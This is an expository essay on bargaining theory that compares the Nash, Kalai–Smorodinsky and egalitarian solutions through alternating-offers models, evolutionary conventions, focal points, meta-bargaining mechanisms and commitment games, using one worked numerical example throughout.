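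In this example, such moves rule out any division that gives one player more than two thirds. As the cost of backing down grows, the range narrows to a single agreement, where the players' payoffs are in the same ratio as their costs. Equal costs therefore produce equal gains, or (42.9, 42.9) in the running example. Dutta calls the result surprising, because earlier ways of perturbing the demand game had led to the Nash solution. But "equal costs" means that retreating by the same step hurts both players equally, which again requires comparing their payoffs.

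### Alternating offers

Negotiators usually talk before they give up, and Ariel Rubinstein published a model of this in 1982. Player 1 proposes a deal, and player 2 either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. They can continue taking turns without limit, but each rejection causes a delay that makes any deal worth less.

Many outcomes are possible if players can threaten to reject anything below some figure. Most of these threats aren't believable, because a player offered slightly less than it demanded would rather accept than wait. Rubinstein therefore required each player's plan to be in its interest at every stage, including stages the plan is meant to avoid. Then each player offers the other exactly what the other could get by waiting one round.

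Suppose each round of delay reduces both payoffs in the running example by 10%. Player 1 then proposes (63.6, 36.4), and player 2 would propose (57.2, 40.5) on its turn. Player 2 accepts 36.4 because that is 90% of 40.5, and player 1 would accept 57.2 because that is 90% of 63.6. Player 1 gains a little from going first. If delay reduces payoffs by only 1%, the two proposals are (60.4, 39.6) and (59.8, 40.0), so they approach (60, 40) as the reduction gets smaller.

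This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Each player's payoff is 10% lower under the other's proposal than under its own, so the two proposals give the same product of payoffs. As delays become trivial, the proposals converge, and two points on the frontier with the same product can converge only where the product is highest. According to *Behavioural Economics*, the result holds for curved frontiers as well as for dividing a fixed sum.

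This result depends on both players losing equally from delay. If player 2 loses twice as fast as player 1, the same procedure leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, (66.7, 33.3). If player 1 loses six times as fast as player 2, it leads to the egalitarian agreement. Small differences in patience don't change the agreement in the running example because the frontier has a corner at (60, 40), but on a smoothly curved frontier any difference would.

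In 1986, Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky examined which disagreement point to use. Suppose again that player 1 has an outside offer worth 40. If each rejected proposal carries a small risk that the talks collapse, leaving player 1 with its outside offer, the disagreement point is (40, 0) and the players agree on (70, 30). But if the talks can't collapse and player 1 can only take the offer by walking out, the offer changes nothing. Player 1 expects 60 from the talks, so its threat to leave for 40 isn't believable. Two players who accept both the Nash solution and the existence of the offer can therefore still differ by 10 on player 1's payoff, because they disagree about what pushes them towards agreement.

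### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed choosing between two equilibria by asking which is riskier to abandon. For each equilibrium, they calculate what each player would lose by switching alone to its part of the other equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product *risk-dominates* the other.

Each player can demand its share under the Nash solution (60 for player 1 and 40 for player 2) or under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (66.7 and 33.3). If both use the Nash solution, player 1 loses 60 by switching to 66.7, because the demands then clash, and player 2 loses 6.7 by switching to 33.3. The product of these losses is 400. If both use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, player 1 loses 6.7 by switching to 60 and player 2 loses 33.3 by switching to 40, for a product of 222. The Nash solution has the larger product, so it risk-dominates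 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

| Solutions compared | Product of losses at the first | Product of losses at the second | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 60 × 6.7 = 400 | 6.7 × 33.3 = 222 | Nash |
| Nash and egalitarian | 17.1 × 40 = 686 | 42.9 × 2.9 = 122 | Nash |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian | 23.8 × 33.3 = 794 | 42.9 × 9.5 = 408 | Kalai–Smorodinsky |

The products measure how confident the players have to be. If each player chooses between its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky demands, player 1 is sure to get 60 by asking for it, and should ask for 66.7 only if it is more than 90% sure that player 2 will settle for 33.3. Player 2 is sure to get 33.3 by asking for it, and should ask for 40 if it is more than 83% sure that player 1 will ask for 60, so the Nash agreement of 60 and 40 needs less confidence.

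Risk dominance adds less support for the Nash solution than it appears to. Let the two agreements be (a, b) and (a′, b′), where a is larger than a′ and b is smaller than b′. The first risk-dominates if (a − a′) × b is larger than a′ × (b′ − b), which simplifies to a × b being larger than a′ × b′. So in the demand game, comparing the losses is the same as comparing the Nash products. The argument gives a reason to care about the product to a player that has no idea what to expect, but not to a player 1 that has seen its partner accept 33.3 every time.

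### Conventions that survive mistakes

Peyton Young studied how a convention could emerge in a population without anyone reasoning about the best solution. For example, landlords and tenants might meet in random pairs to agree on how to share a crop. Most choose whatever would do best against the other side's recent behaviour, but occasionally someone chooses at random. Any efficient agreement that gives both sides something can become customary. Eventually, enough random choices coincide to shift everyone to a different custom. If random choices are very rare, then over a long enough period the population spends nearly all its time in the custom that is hardest to displace.

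Young's 1993 model used the demand game and, as Hwang and colleagues report, selected the Nash solution. *Conventional Contracts* (Young 1998) instead used a game in which both sides get nothing unless they name exactly the same contract, and it selected the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The results differ because asking for too little has different consequences in the two games. Suppose the custom is (60, 40), with landlords as player 1, and some tenants mistakenly name the deal that gives the landlord all 100. In the contract game, a landlord who names 60 gets nothing from these tenants. When they make up 37.5% of tenants, a landlord does as well by naming 100 as by naming 60, since 37.5% of 100 equals 62.5% of 60. In the demand game, a landlord who asks for 60 gets it from the mistaken tenants too, so asking for 100 is better only if they make up more than 60% of tenants.

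In the demand game, people upset a custom by mistakenly asking for too much. If 1.7% of tenants ask for slightly more than 40, a landlord does as well by asking for 59 and always getting it as by asking for 60 and sometimes getting nothing. The figures below give the smallest share of one side that has to make mistakes to upset each custom. For the demand game, they assume that demands change in steps of one unit of player 1's payoff.

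| Custom | Contract game | Demand game |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 40% | 1.5% |
| Nash | 37.5% | 1.7% |
| Egalitarian | 30% | 0.4% |

In the contract game, people abandon a custom for the chance of their best possible deal, so the most stable custom gives both sides the same fraction of their best possible payoff. In the demand game, they lower their demands by one small step, so under the most stable custom that step reduces both sides' payoffs by the same proportion.

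Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, put both games into one model, with a parameter for how much of their demands people receive when something is left over. They doubted that people in economic conflicts experiment with contracts that would make them worse off, so they assumed that people who depart from the custom always ask for more. With this change, the contract game also leads to the Nash solution. In an example with three contracts, worth (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1), random mistakes favour the second and deliberate departures favour the first, which reduces player 1's payoff from 12 to 5.

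Hwang and colleagues instead assumed that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. If people also err only by asking for more, the contract game selects the egalitarian solution. The poorer side has the least to lose by experimenting, so the most stable custom is the one that makes that side as well off as possible. If people err in both directions, the model selects a new solution, under which raising a player's best possible payoff can leave that player worse off.

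Hwang and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 participants at a Hong Kong university to see which mistakes people make. In each session, two groups of ten played a contract game with five options for 200 rounds. Nobody knew the other group's payoffs. More than 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 that weren't, 844 were consistent with asking for more, and people departed from the best reply more often when the best reply paid them less. Hwang and colleagues extrapolate from this pattern of mistakes that the egalitarian solution is the most likely of the four to become the norm in the long run, but they acknowledge that the sessions were too short to observe long-run norms. Three of the five sessions settled on the Nash contract, one on the Kalai–Smorodinsky contract and one on the egalitarian contract.

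All these models are less useful in practice because their long-run predictions take so long to apply. If 1% of people err in each round, independently of one another, it would take an extremely long time for 40% of a large population to err at once. Until then, the population keeps whatever custom it started with.

### Focal points

History, or anything else that makes one agreement stand out, can therefore matter more than any of these calculations. Schelling called such an agreement a focal point. He asked people where and when in New York they would meet someone they couldn't communicate with. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon, although the payoffs didn't favour either choice.

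A focal point can also come from the payoffs. *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas, 2016) discusses a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose "Hi", 1 each if both choose "Lo", and nothing otherwise. Both choosing "Hi" and both choosing "Lo" are equilibria, but people choose "Hi" more than 90% of the time. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater explain such choices by "virtual bargaining", in which people ask themselves what they would agree on if they could talk, and then do their part. In their model, the agreement is the one that maximises the Nash product.

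Radzvilas objects that the product can't be calculated without a disagreement point, and a game with several equilibria has several candidates. In Chicken, for example, if the disagreement point is the equilibrium in which both players randomise, with payoffs (1.5, 1.5), the Nash solution is for both to swerve, with payoffs (2, 2). If it is the equilibrium in which player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, the Nash solution is that same equilibrium, with payoffs (3, 1). Choosing a disagreement point therefore means choosing an equilibrium, which was the original problem.

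A solution might stand out because its axioms are plausible. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents in distant parts of the universe who try to cooperate without any contact. They can't negotiate, so they need a compromise that all of them would think of. After reviewing the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, Treutlein concludes that the Nash solution could be that compromise. This seems right if the agents know the same literature and weigh its axioms in the same way, but that is a lot to assume of agents without contact.

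Laboratory bargainers respond strongly to what they know about each other. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports one of a series of experiments testing game-theoretic models. In the basic design, two players divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize. If the prizes are $20 and $5, a 50–50 split equalises the players' chances of winning, and a 20–80 split equalises their expected winnings at $4. The Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes, because the size of a prize only changes the units. Players who knew only their own prize tended to divide the tickets about equally, while players who knew both prizes moved towards equal expected winnings. Under Nash's theory the extra information should have made no difference, but it gave the players a second focal point. Hwang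 and colleagues hid payoffs from their participants for this reason, after pilot sessions in which people seemed to apply norms from outside the laboratory.

Experimenters can also create a focal point through experience. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) conditioned groups of subjects to use four different bargaining solutions, then had them play Nash's demand game over an extended period to see whether the conditioning would last. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review, cites this work among the evidence that inducing an equilibrium can have persistent effects. The review also explains that experimenters prefer to test focal points by changing labels because hardly anyone cares about a label for its own sake. People who split a sum equally may be coordinating on an obvious answer or may simply like equality, and the lottery-ticket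 results are open to both readings.

In the running example, (60, 40) is one of the three original deals and needs no lottery, so it stands out even to players who have never heard of Nash. It would lose this advantage if someone described the same set of payoffs with a different list of deals. The egalitarian agreement stands out to players who can see both payoffs and trust the units, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement is harder to spot.

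### From choosing a solution to choosing a model

The Nash solution has the most derivations, but they overlap considerably. Smoothing, alternating offers, risk dominance and Young's demand game all rest on comparing what the players stand to lose in proportion to what they have, and this always leads to maximizing the product of their gains. A player who rejects that comparison in one model has the same reason to reject it in the others.

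Models do help when the environment fixes the bargaining procedure. For example, a marketplace may accept only identical contracts, or the players may exchange offers and lose equally from delay. A player can use such facts to predict where the other will settle. The dispute over which solution to use then becomes partly factual, and evidence can help resolve that part.

Modelling the bargaining procedure is less help when the players, or the people who build them, can choose that procedure. Player 1 would propose a contract game with random mistakes, and player 2 would propose demands that carry the same penalty for either player to withdraw. Player 1's payoffs under those models are 66.7 and 42.9, so the players still disagree over the same 23.8. Commitments also undermine some of the models. Rubinstein's players settle near (60, 40) because each is always free to accept a reasonable offer,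 but a player that has bound itself to refuse anything below 66.7 has given up that freedom.

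## Bargaining over which solution to use

Negotiators do argue about principles. Nalebuff (2019) recalls negotiating with a partner 2,000 times the size of his side. The partner could buy ingredients so cheaply that working together could save $5 million, and the two sides had to decide how to split it. They could look at the split in more than one way, for instance by how much each side gives up relative to its ideal outcome. Nalebuff expects each side to pick the perspective that favours it, and he notes that people can pick axioms in the same way.

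Meta-bargaining theory treats this argument as a game in which each player names a bargaining solution. A rule, called a mechanism, then turns the two named solutions into an agreement. Under a well-chosen rule, two players with different ideas of fairness might still reach a predictable agreement.

### Van Damme's procedure

Van Damme (1986) proposed the first such rule in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Each player names a solution and demands what that solution gives it. If the demands are incompatible, the procedure removes every deal that gives either player more than it demanded. It then applies the same two solutions to the remaining deals to get new demands, and repeats these steps until the demands are compatible or as close to compatible as we like.

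The players may only name solutions that satisfy the familiar conditions of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, as well as risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity requires that a player never do worse when its partner is more risk-averse. For example, two players who divide $100 get $50 each if both players' payoffs are proportional to the money they get. If player 2's payoff is instead the square root of its money, player 2 is more risk-averse, and player 1 gets about $67 under the Nash solution and $62 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

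Those two solutions meet all four conditions. The egalitarian solution, player 2's favourite in the running example, fails scale invariance, so player 2 can't name it. Suppose player 2 names the Nash solution instead, and player 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky.

| Round | Highest payoffs still available | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 50 | 66.7 | 40 |
| 2 | 66.7 and 40 | 62.5 | 40 |
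| 3 | 62.5 and 40 | 61.0 | 40 |
| 4 | 61.0 and 40 | 60.4 | 40 |

The first cut reduces player 1's highest payoff by a third and player 2's by a fifth. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on those highest payoffs, so it now gives player 1 less. The Nash solution changes only if a cut removes the deal it had chosen, and no cut removes (60, 40). Player 2 therefore never changes its demand, player 1 lowers its demand a little in each round, and the demands approach (60, 40).

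Van Damme proved that among the admissible solutions, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both players name it, neither can gain by naming another. The theorem covers many more than two solutions, since the agreements that admissible solutions pick in any given problem form an unbroken stretch of the frontier.

One half of the theorem is easy to see. A player who names the Nash solution never lowers its demand, and no deal that meets this demand gives the other player more than its own Nash payoff. For the other half, here are the outcomes when each player can name either of two solutions:

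| | Player 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky | Player 2 names Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 66.7, 33.3 | 60, 40 |
| **Player 1 names Nash** | 60, 33.3 | 60, 40 |

If both players name Kalai–Smorodinsky, player 2 can raise its payoff from 33.3 to 40 by switching. Asking for more is safe here because a clash only starts another round, whereas in the ordinary demand game player 2 would have got nothing by asking for 40.

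Player 1 gets 60 whichever solution it names, so it could keep naming Kalai–Smorodinsky forever and doesn't have to change its mind about fairness. The theorem predicts the outcome, but gives player 1 no reason to think that (60, 40) is the fairer agreement.

In the bottom left cell, both players ask for less than they could have had, the procedure grants both demands, and 6.7 goes unclaimed. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, pointed out that the mechanism can produce inefficient outcomes like this one, and modified it. The modified mechanism reaches the same conclusions and has some additional desirable properties.

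### What the four conditions keep out

The Nash solution wins because it does not change when the procedure removes possible agreements. The egalitarian solution does not change either, and it would do just as well if the conditions allowed it. Suppose player 2 names the egalitarian solution and player 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky. Player 2 keeps demanding 42.9, while player 1's demand falls from 66.7 to 60.9, 57.4, then 54.8, and approaches 42.9, which gives player 2 the agreement it wanted.

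If player 1 names the Nash solution and player 2 names the egalitarian one, the demands are 60 and 42.9 in every round, so the procedure never reaches an agreement. If both players then get nothing, the Nash agreement and the egalitarian agreement are both equilibrium outcomes, and the players still face the problem of choosing between the two solutions.

The theorem therefore depends heavily on scale invariance. A player who thinks that equal gains are fair rejects that condition and has no reason to accept a contest that excludes its view. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the restriction. In its game, any number of players can name any bargaining solution, and the result is still the Nash solution. This answers the objection about excluded solutions, but it requires a different game.

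Player 1 can also object to the cuts. It asked for 66.7 because it could have gained as much as 100. The procedure treats that request as giving up everything above 66.7, then recalculates player 1's fair share as if the better deals had never existed. A Kalai–Smorodinsky player thinks the removed deals still matter, because it rejects Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. A defender can reply that player 1 loses nothing it claimed, and that someone who believes in a solution should be willing to apply it to whatever deals are left. Van Damme also showed that a much weaker axiom, recursivity, can replace Nash's. But player 1 still has to accept some condition of this kind before the procedure's result gives it any reason to change its view.

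### Different rules, different winners

Other theorists kept the idea of naming solutions but changed the rule for clashes. In 1988, Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution became the only winner. Chun's mechanism can also leave gains unclaimed. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2002) describes a further modification that keeps the same winner and has some desirable properties Chun's lacks. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies Chun's mechanism differently, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every game.

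Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, studied a step-by-step rule in which each player names a bargaining solution and the average of the two outcomes becomes the next disagreement point. Whatever the other player names, each player's single best choice is the dictatorial solution that gives it as much as possible. The result is the discrete Raiffa solution. In the running example, player 1 asks for (100, 0) and player 2 for (0, 50), which average to (50, 25). From there, the best deals for the two players are (75, 25) and (50, 41.7), which average to (62.5, 33.3). One more step takes them to the frontier at (64.6, 35.4). Although neither player names a fair solution, this agreement lies between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky ones.

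| Rule for clashes | Solution it leads to | Payoffs in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's cuts | Nash | 60, 40 |
| Chun's modification | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7, 33.3 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's modification of Chun's rule | Egalitarian | 42.9, 42.9 |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | 64.6, 35.4 |

A rule can also compromise between the two named solutions instead of choosing one of them. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, proposed a procedure that improves the disagreement point in each round until it reaches the frontier. Suppose each round guarantees each player the smaller of the two payoffs that the named solutions give that player. If player 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 names the egalitarian solution, the first guarantees are 42.9 for player 1 and 33.3 for player 2. With these as the new disagreement point, Kalai–Smorodinsky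 gives (59.7, 40.1) and the egalitarian solution gives (51.0, 41.5), so the guarantees rise to 51.0 and 40.1. Over further rounds, they approach (52.9, 41.2).

This seems a decent compromise if both players are sincere, but a player can exploit it by naming its dictatorial solution instead. If player 1 does this, player 2's guarantee stays at 0 while player 1's rises from 42.9 to 71.4 to 85.7 and approaches 100. If both players do it, the guarantees stay at (0, 0). A compromise rule of this kind therefore needs some limit on what the players may name, and whoever sets the limit influences the division.

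Changing one detail of a mechanism can change which solution the players reach. In a model by Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2004), players first make claims, and a player accepts a compromise only if it can't gain by pursuing its claim in an ultimatum. The player that resists the other's claim less may propose the compromise. If the players can't revise their claims, they make compatible claims and reach the Nash solution. If they can revise them freely, they claim as much as possible and reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the running example, they would then claim 100 and 50 and reach (66.7, 33.3), where each gives up a third of its claim.

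A claim that a player can't revise is a commitment, so in this model the ability to commit moves the agreement from (66.7, 33.3) to (60, 40). Player 2 therefore prefers binding claims, while player 1 prefers revisable ones.

### Who chooses the rule?

Players who disagree over which solution to use can also disagree over the rule for resolving the clash. Player 1 would propose Chun's rule, which gives it 66.7, and player 2 would propose the rule that gives each player 42.9. They would then need a rule for choosing between these rules, and each would again favour whichever gives it more. As long as both can work out which agreement each rule leads to, choosing a rule amounts to choosing an agreement.

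Deriving mechanisms from axioms doesn't solve this problem. *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Peris, Subiza and Marco, 1995) proposed a way to compromise between two views of a just outcome and derived it from axioms. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) introduced another mechanism, which can lead to the Nash solution when the players hold two dual versions of egalitarianism, and compared its axioms with those of rival mechanisms. Several mechanisms now have respectable axioms, as several solutions already did, and a player can choose among the mechanisms according to its own payoff.

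Many of these rules lead to the Nash solution, but that reflects what theorists have looked for more than what two bargainers should accept. Theorists designed several of the rules to see whether they could justify the Nash solution, and Chun's rule shows that they can do the same for a rival.

A better reply is to choose the solution before anyone knows what the problem will be. Suppose two players adopt a solution while each is equally likely to end up in either position of the running example, and each measures its payoffs in both positions on the same scale. Each then expects a payoff of 50 under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and 42.9 under the egalitarian one. Both would therefore reject the egalitarian solution and be indifferent between the other two. Choosing early removes most of the conflict, but only if the players don't know their positions. A player that expects to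 have more to gain in most of its negotiations will still hold out for Kalai–Smorodinsky.

Another approach is to ask which solution an impartial arbitrator would choose. As Vartiainen (2007) reports, Kim Border and Uzi Segal put axioms on an arbitrator's preferences over bargaining solutions, and their analysis supports the Nash solution. The arbitrator has no stake in the division, so is not tempted to pick whichever solution benefits them most. But the players can still dispute the arbitrator's axioms, and they have to agree to have an arbitrator.

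The most convincing way to stop the regress is to find something the players don't choose. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) considers societies where people may be able to impose an outcome that departs from the accepted norm, but only at a cost. Tatur works out which agreements are easiest to sustain as part of a norm that everybody will want to follow. The costs of breaking a norm are facts about the world, so two players can investigate them without first agreeing on what is fair.

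The answer depends heavily on those facts. Different assumptions about the technology for imposing outcomes lead to the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else. For people who can't or won't make assumptions that specific, Tatur derives sets of possible agreements instead of a single one. The approach therefore works best when the environment is settled and both players can observe the costs. It is less useful to players who can change the costs, for example by building themselves so that backing down costs them more.

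### When someone else imposes the rule

The regress doesn't arise if the players have no say in the rule. A court or a marketplace might require both sides to follow van Damme's procedure. Two players can then disagree about fairness without ending up with nothing, and neither needs to know in advance which admissible solution the other will name. In the table above, player 2 can guarantee its 40 by naming the Nash solution, whichever of the two solutions player 1 names. Something similar holds for disagreement points. Vartiainen credits Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal with showing that if the players choose the disagreement point themselves under a fixed, well-behaved arbitration scheme, the game has a unique equilibrium outcome.

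But whoever imposes the rule is then choosing between the solutions. A court gives player 1 about 60 if it adopts van Damme's procedure and 66.7 if it adopts Chun's. It can defend its choice by citing the axioms, the costs of enforcement or the need for some rule, but it can't call the procedure neutral between the solutions.

The rule also has to bind the players to a solution rather than to a fixed demand. Van Damme's player 1 lowers its demand from 66.7 to 62.5 because it has agreed to reapply its solution to the remaining deals. If player 1 had committed to demanding 66.7 in every round, and player 2 named the Nash solution, their demands would clash in every round.

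## Committing to a demand before the other side does

When one player visibly commits to a demand, the other must choose between taking what is left and getting nothing. In Schelling's example, a house buyer commits himself with a bet, but a player can also stake a job or a reputation. Dutta describes a union leader who risks his job and a president who risks a harder re-election if they accept less than they announced.

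If only one player can commit, its commitment determines which agreement they reach, and that agreement needn't match any of the three solutions. Player 2 prefers a payoff of 1 to nothing, so player 1 should commit to demanding 99 rather than 66.7. If only player 2 can commit, it should demand 49 and leave player 1 with 6. A player would demand no more than its fair share only if it cared about fairness or doubted that the other player would accept such a small payoff.

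People in laboratory experiments tend to commit to roughly even splits. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people played an ultimatum game over 12 euros, in which the proposer still got 2 euros if they failed to agree. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum. A selfish responder would demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the same 2 euros as a failed deal, but responders typically asked for about half. When both sides could commit simultaneously, both stayed close to an even split, and by the late rounds they lost almost nothing to failed deals. Without commitments, failed deals remained common. These results are encouraging, but an even split is an especially obvious agreement when people are dividing money, and the running example has no equivalent.

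### When both players can commit

Suppose each player irrevocably demands its share under either its own favourite solution or the other player's, without seeing the other's demand. Player 1 demands 66.7 or 42.9, and player 2 demands 42.9 or 33.3.

Player 1 is sure to get 42.9 if it asks for it, but if it insists on 66.7, it gets that only if player 2 yields. Player 1 should therefore insist if it thinks player 2 will yield with a probability above 42.9/66.7, or about 64%. Player 2 can be sure of 33.3, so it should insist on 42.9 if it thinks player 1 will yield with a probability above 33.3/42.9, or about 78%.

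Both players can hold such beliefs. If player 1 puts the probability at 80%, it expects 53.3 from insisting. If player 2 puts it at 90%, it expects 38.6. Both insist and get 0. Conflict is always wasteful in hindsight, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that this doesn't mean the players chose badly given what they believed at the time.

Two players with different priors can clash every time, but clashes would be rarer if the players' beliefs were accurate. In the equilibrium where both randomise, player 2 yields 9/14 of the time and player 1 yields 7/9 of the time, so they clash in 5/14 × 2/9, or about 8%, of cases.

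A perfect ability to commit does not narrow down the agreements either. Chlaß and Miettinen cite 2009 work by Ludovic Renou and by Sophie Bade and co-authors, who considered costless commitments that never fail and last forever. They showed that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium outcome when players can make such commitments. In the demand game, every matching pair of demands therefore remains an equilibrium outcome.

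### Commitments that may fail

Most real commitments are less reliable. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models Schelling's informal argument about such commitments. Each of two players makes a demand before learning how large a penalty it would face for backing down. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduces Crawford's main results with a simpler model. With probability q, a player's penalty is too large for backing down to be worthwhile. Otherwise there is no penalty.

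Suppose the players are dividing 100, q is 40%, and both plan to ask for 50. Player 1 considers asking for 75 instead:

| Who is unable to back down? | Probability | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 | 24% | 75 |
| Only player 2 | 24% | 50 |
| Neither (each takes the other's offer and they split the rest) | 36% | 62.5 |
| Both | 16% | 0 |

Player 1 raises its demand, despite a 16% risk of getting nothing, because doing so gives it an average of 52.5. Dutta proves that when q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict. When q is higher, incompatible demands are more likely to leave both players with nothing, which can deter them from asking for more. But an equilibrium with conflict exists for every q strictly between 0 and 1. In the one Dutta constructs, each player demands (1 + q)/2 of the total. With q at 40%, each demands 70 and averages only 42.

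Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a bleaker result by finding which choices remain after the players rule out every choice that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other player does. To apply their argument to the running example, suppose the players will settle on (60, 40) if neither commits. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit. A flexible player accepts whatever a committed player leaves.

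Player 1 has no reason to commit to 60 or less. It gets 60 anyway if player 2 is flexible, and if player 2 has committed, player 1 can take the remainder without paying to commit. By the same reasoning, player 2 never commits to 40 or less. Each player can therefore infer that its own commitment will clash with any commitment the other has made. The size of a demand matters only when the other player is flexible, and a flexible player accepts anything. So a player that commits should demand everything, which is 100 for player 1 and 50 for player 2.

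If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain: player 1 commits and takes everything, player 2 does, or both randomise and usually clash. If committing reduces a player's payoff by 1, they clash about 88% of the time when both randomise.

If commitments can fail, only one outcome remains, and both players attempt to commit. The payoffs below assume that each attempt succeeds half the time, and leave out the small cost:

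| | Player 2 stays flexible | Player 2 attempts to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays flexible** | 60, 40 | 30, 45 |
| **Player 1 attempts to commit** | 80, 20 | 40, 22.5 |

Each player does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does. When commitments were certain, a player that expected the other to commit did best to give way. Now it does better to try anyway, because the other's attempt may fail while its own succeeds. The possibility of failure has turned Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players attempt to commit and each succeeds independently with probability q, they clash with probability q². The chance of a clash is 25% in this table and would be 81% if attempts succeeded 90% of the time. More reliable commitments therefore make a clash more likely, until commitments become perfectly reliable.

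*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* stresses two conditions for this result: the players can attempt to commit only before negotiations begin, and the attempts may fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen's later paper *Tough negotiations* (2014) studies players who can make new commitments as old ones lapse. These players start with incompatible commitments and reach agreement when one lapses, so the conflict delays the deal instead of preventing it. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

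Dutta objects that in the 2008 model, a player whose attempt to commit fails has to back down whatever the other does. A negotiator who was free to choose would stand firm if the other were about to give in. Dutta also shows that the risk of conflict depends on allowing only two costs of backing down, zero and prohibitive. In an alternative version, the cost can take any value in between, and both players learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. A greedy demand then gives the opponent more reason to stand firm, as it does when the costs are known in advance. If both players face the same cost, no equilibrium involves conflict. Conflict also disappears if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

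Greedy demands can also hurt the player making them when the players meet again. In Pei (2025), *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, two players divide something in every round. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached, so a player that gives way once sets a precedent against itself. Pei constructs equilibria in which patient players demand exactly half in almost every round, provided that committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. For example, suppose a player's payoff is the square root of its share, each round counts 1% less than the one before, and committing reduces a player's payoff by 0.01. By Pei's formulas, starting from an even split, each player then demands half about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible about 2.4% of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 rounds. Players rarely demand everything because this works only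 against a flexible player, and the risk of setting a bad precedent makes players seldom flexible.

The same game also has equilibria with a lot of conflict. Pei's two players have identical preferences, so all three bargaining solutions recommend an even split. Players who agree on what is fair can thus use commitments to protect it, but this doesn't help players choose between 66.7 and 42.9.

### A small chance of stubbornness

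In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007), commitment leads to a single division. Each player is almost certainly an ordinary bargainer, but has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy, such as never accepting less than a certain amount. No player chooses to be bound. Ordinary players can imitate stubborn ones, and can stop at any moment by accepting the other player's offer.

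The mechanism is easiest to see in an earlier model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, where the players do nothing while they wait. Suppose player 1 insists on 66.7 and player 2 on 42.9. Each day of delay reduces a player's payoff by 1%, and each thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other is truly stubborn. Player 1 could accept player 2's demand today and get 42.9. By waiting a day, it loses 0.43 but gains 23.8 if player 2 gives in, so it is willing to wait if the chance of that is at least 1.8% a day. Player 2 could accept player 1's demand and get 33.3. By waiting a day, it loses 0.33 but gains only 9.5 if player 1 gives in, so it needs the chance of that to be at least 3.5% a day.

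In equilibrium, each player gives in at just the rate that keeps the other willing to wait. Player 1's rate is higher, so it soon starts to look stubborn if it hasn't given in. It would take about 200 days to convince player 2 that it is stubborn, while player 2 would need nearly 400 to convince player 1. Player 2 can foresee this, and in the only equilibrium it gives in at the very start with a probability of more than 96%.

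Player 2 should therefore ask for less. If it insists on 40, the daily rates are 5% for player 1 and 9% for player 2, and player 1 now gives in early. In general, the player whose proposal has the larger product of payoffs wins. Player 1's proposal of (66.7, 33.3) has a product of 2,222, which beats the 1,837 of (42.9, 42.9) but loses to the 2,400 of (60, 40). As the chance of stubbornness shrinks towards zero, both players' expected payoffs approach the Nash solution.

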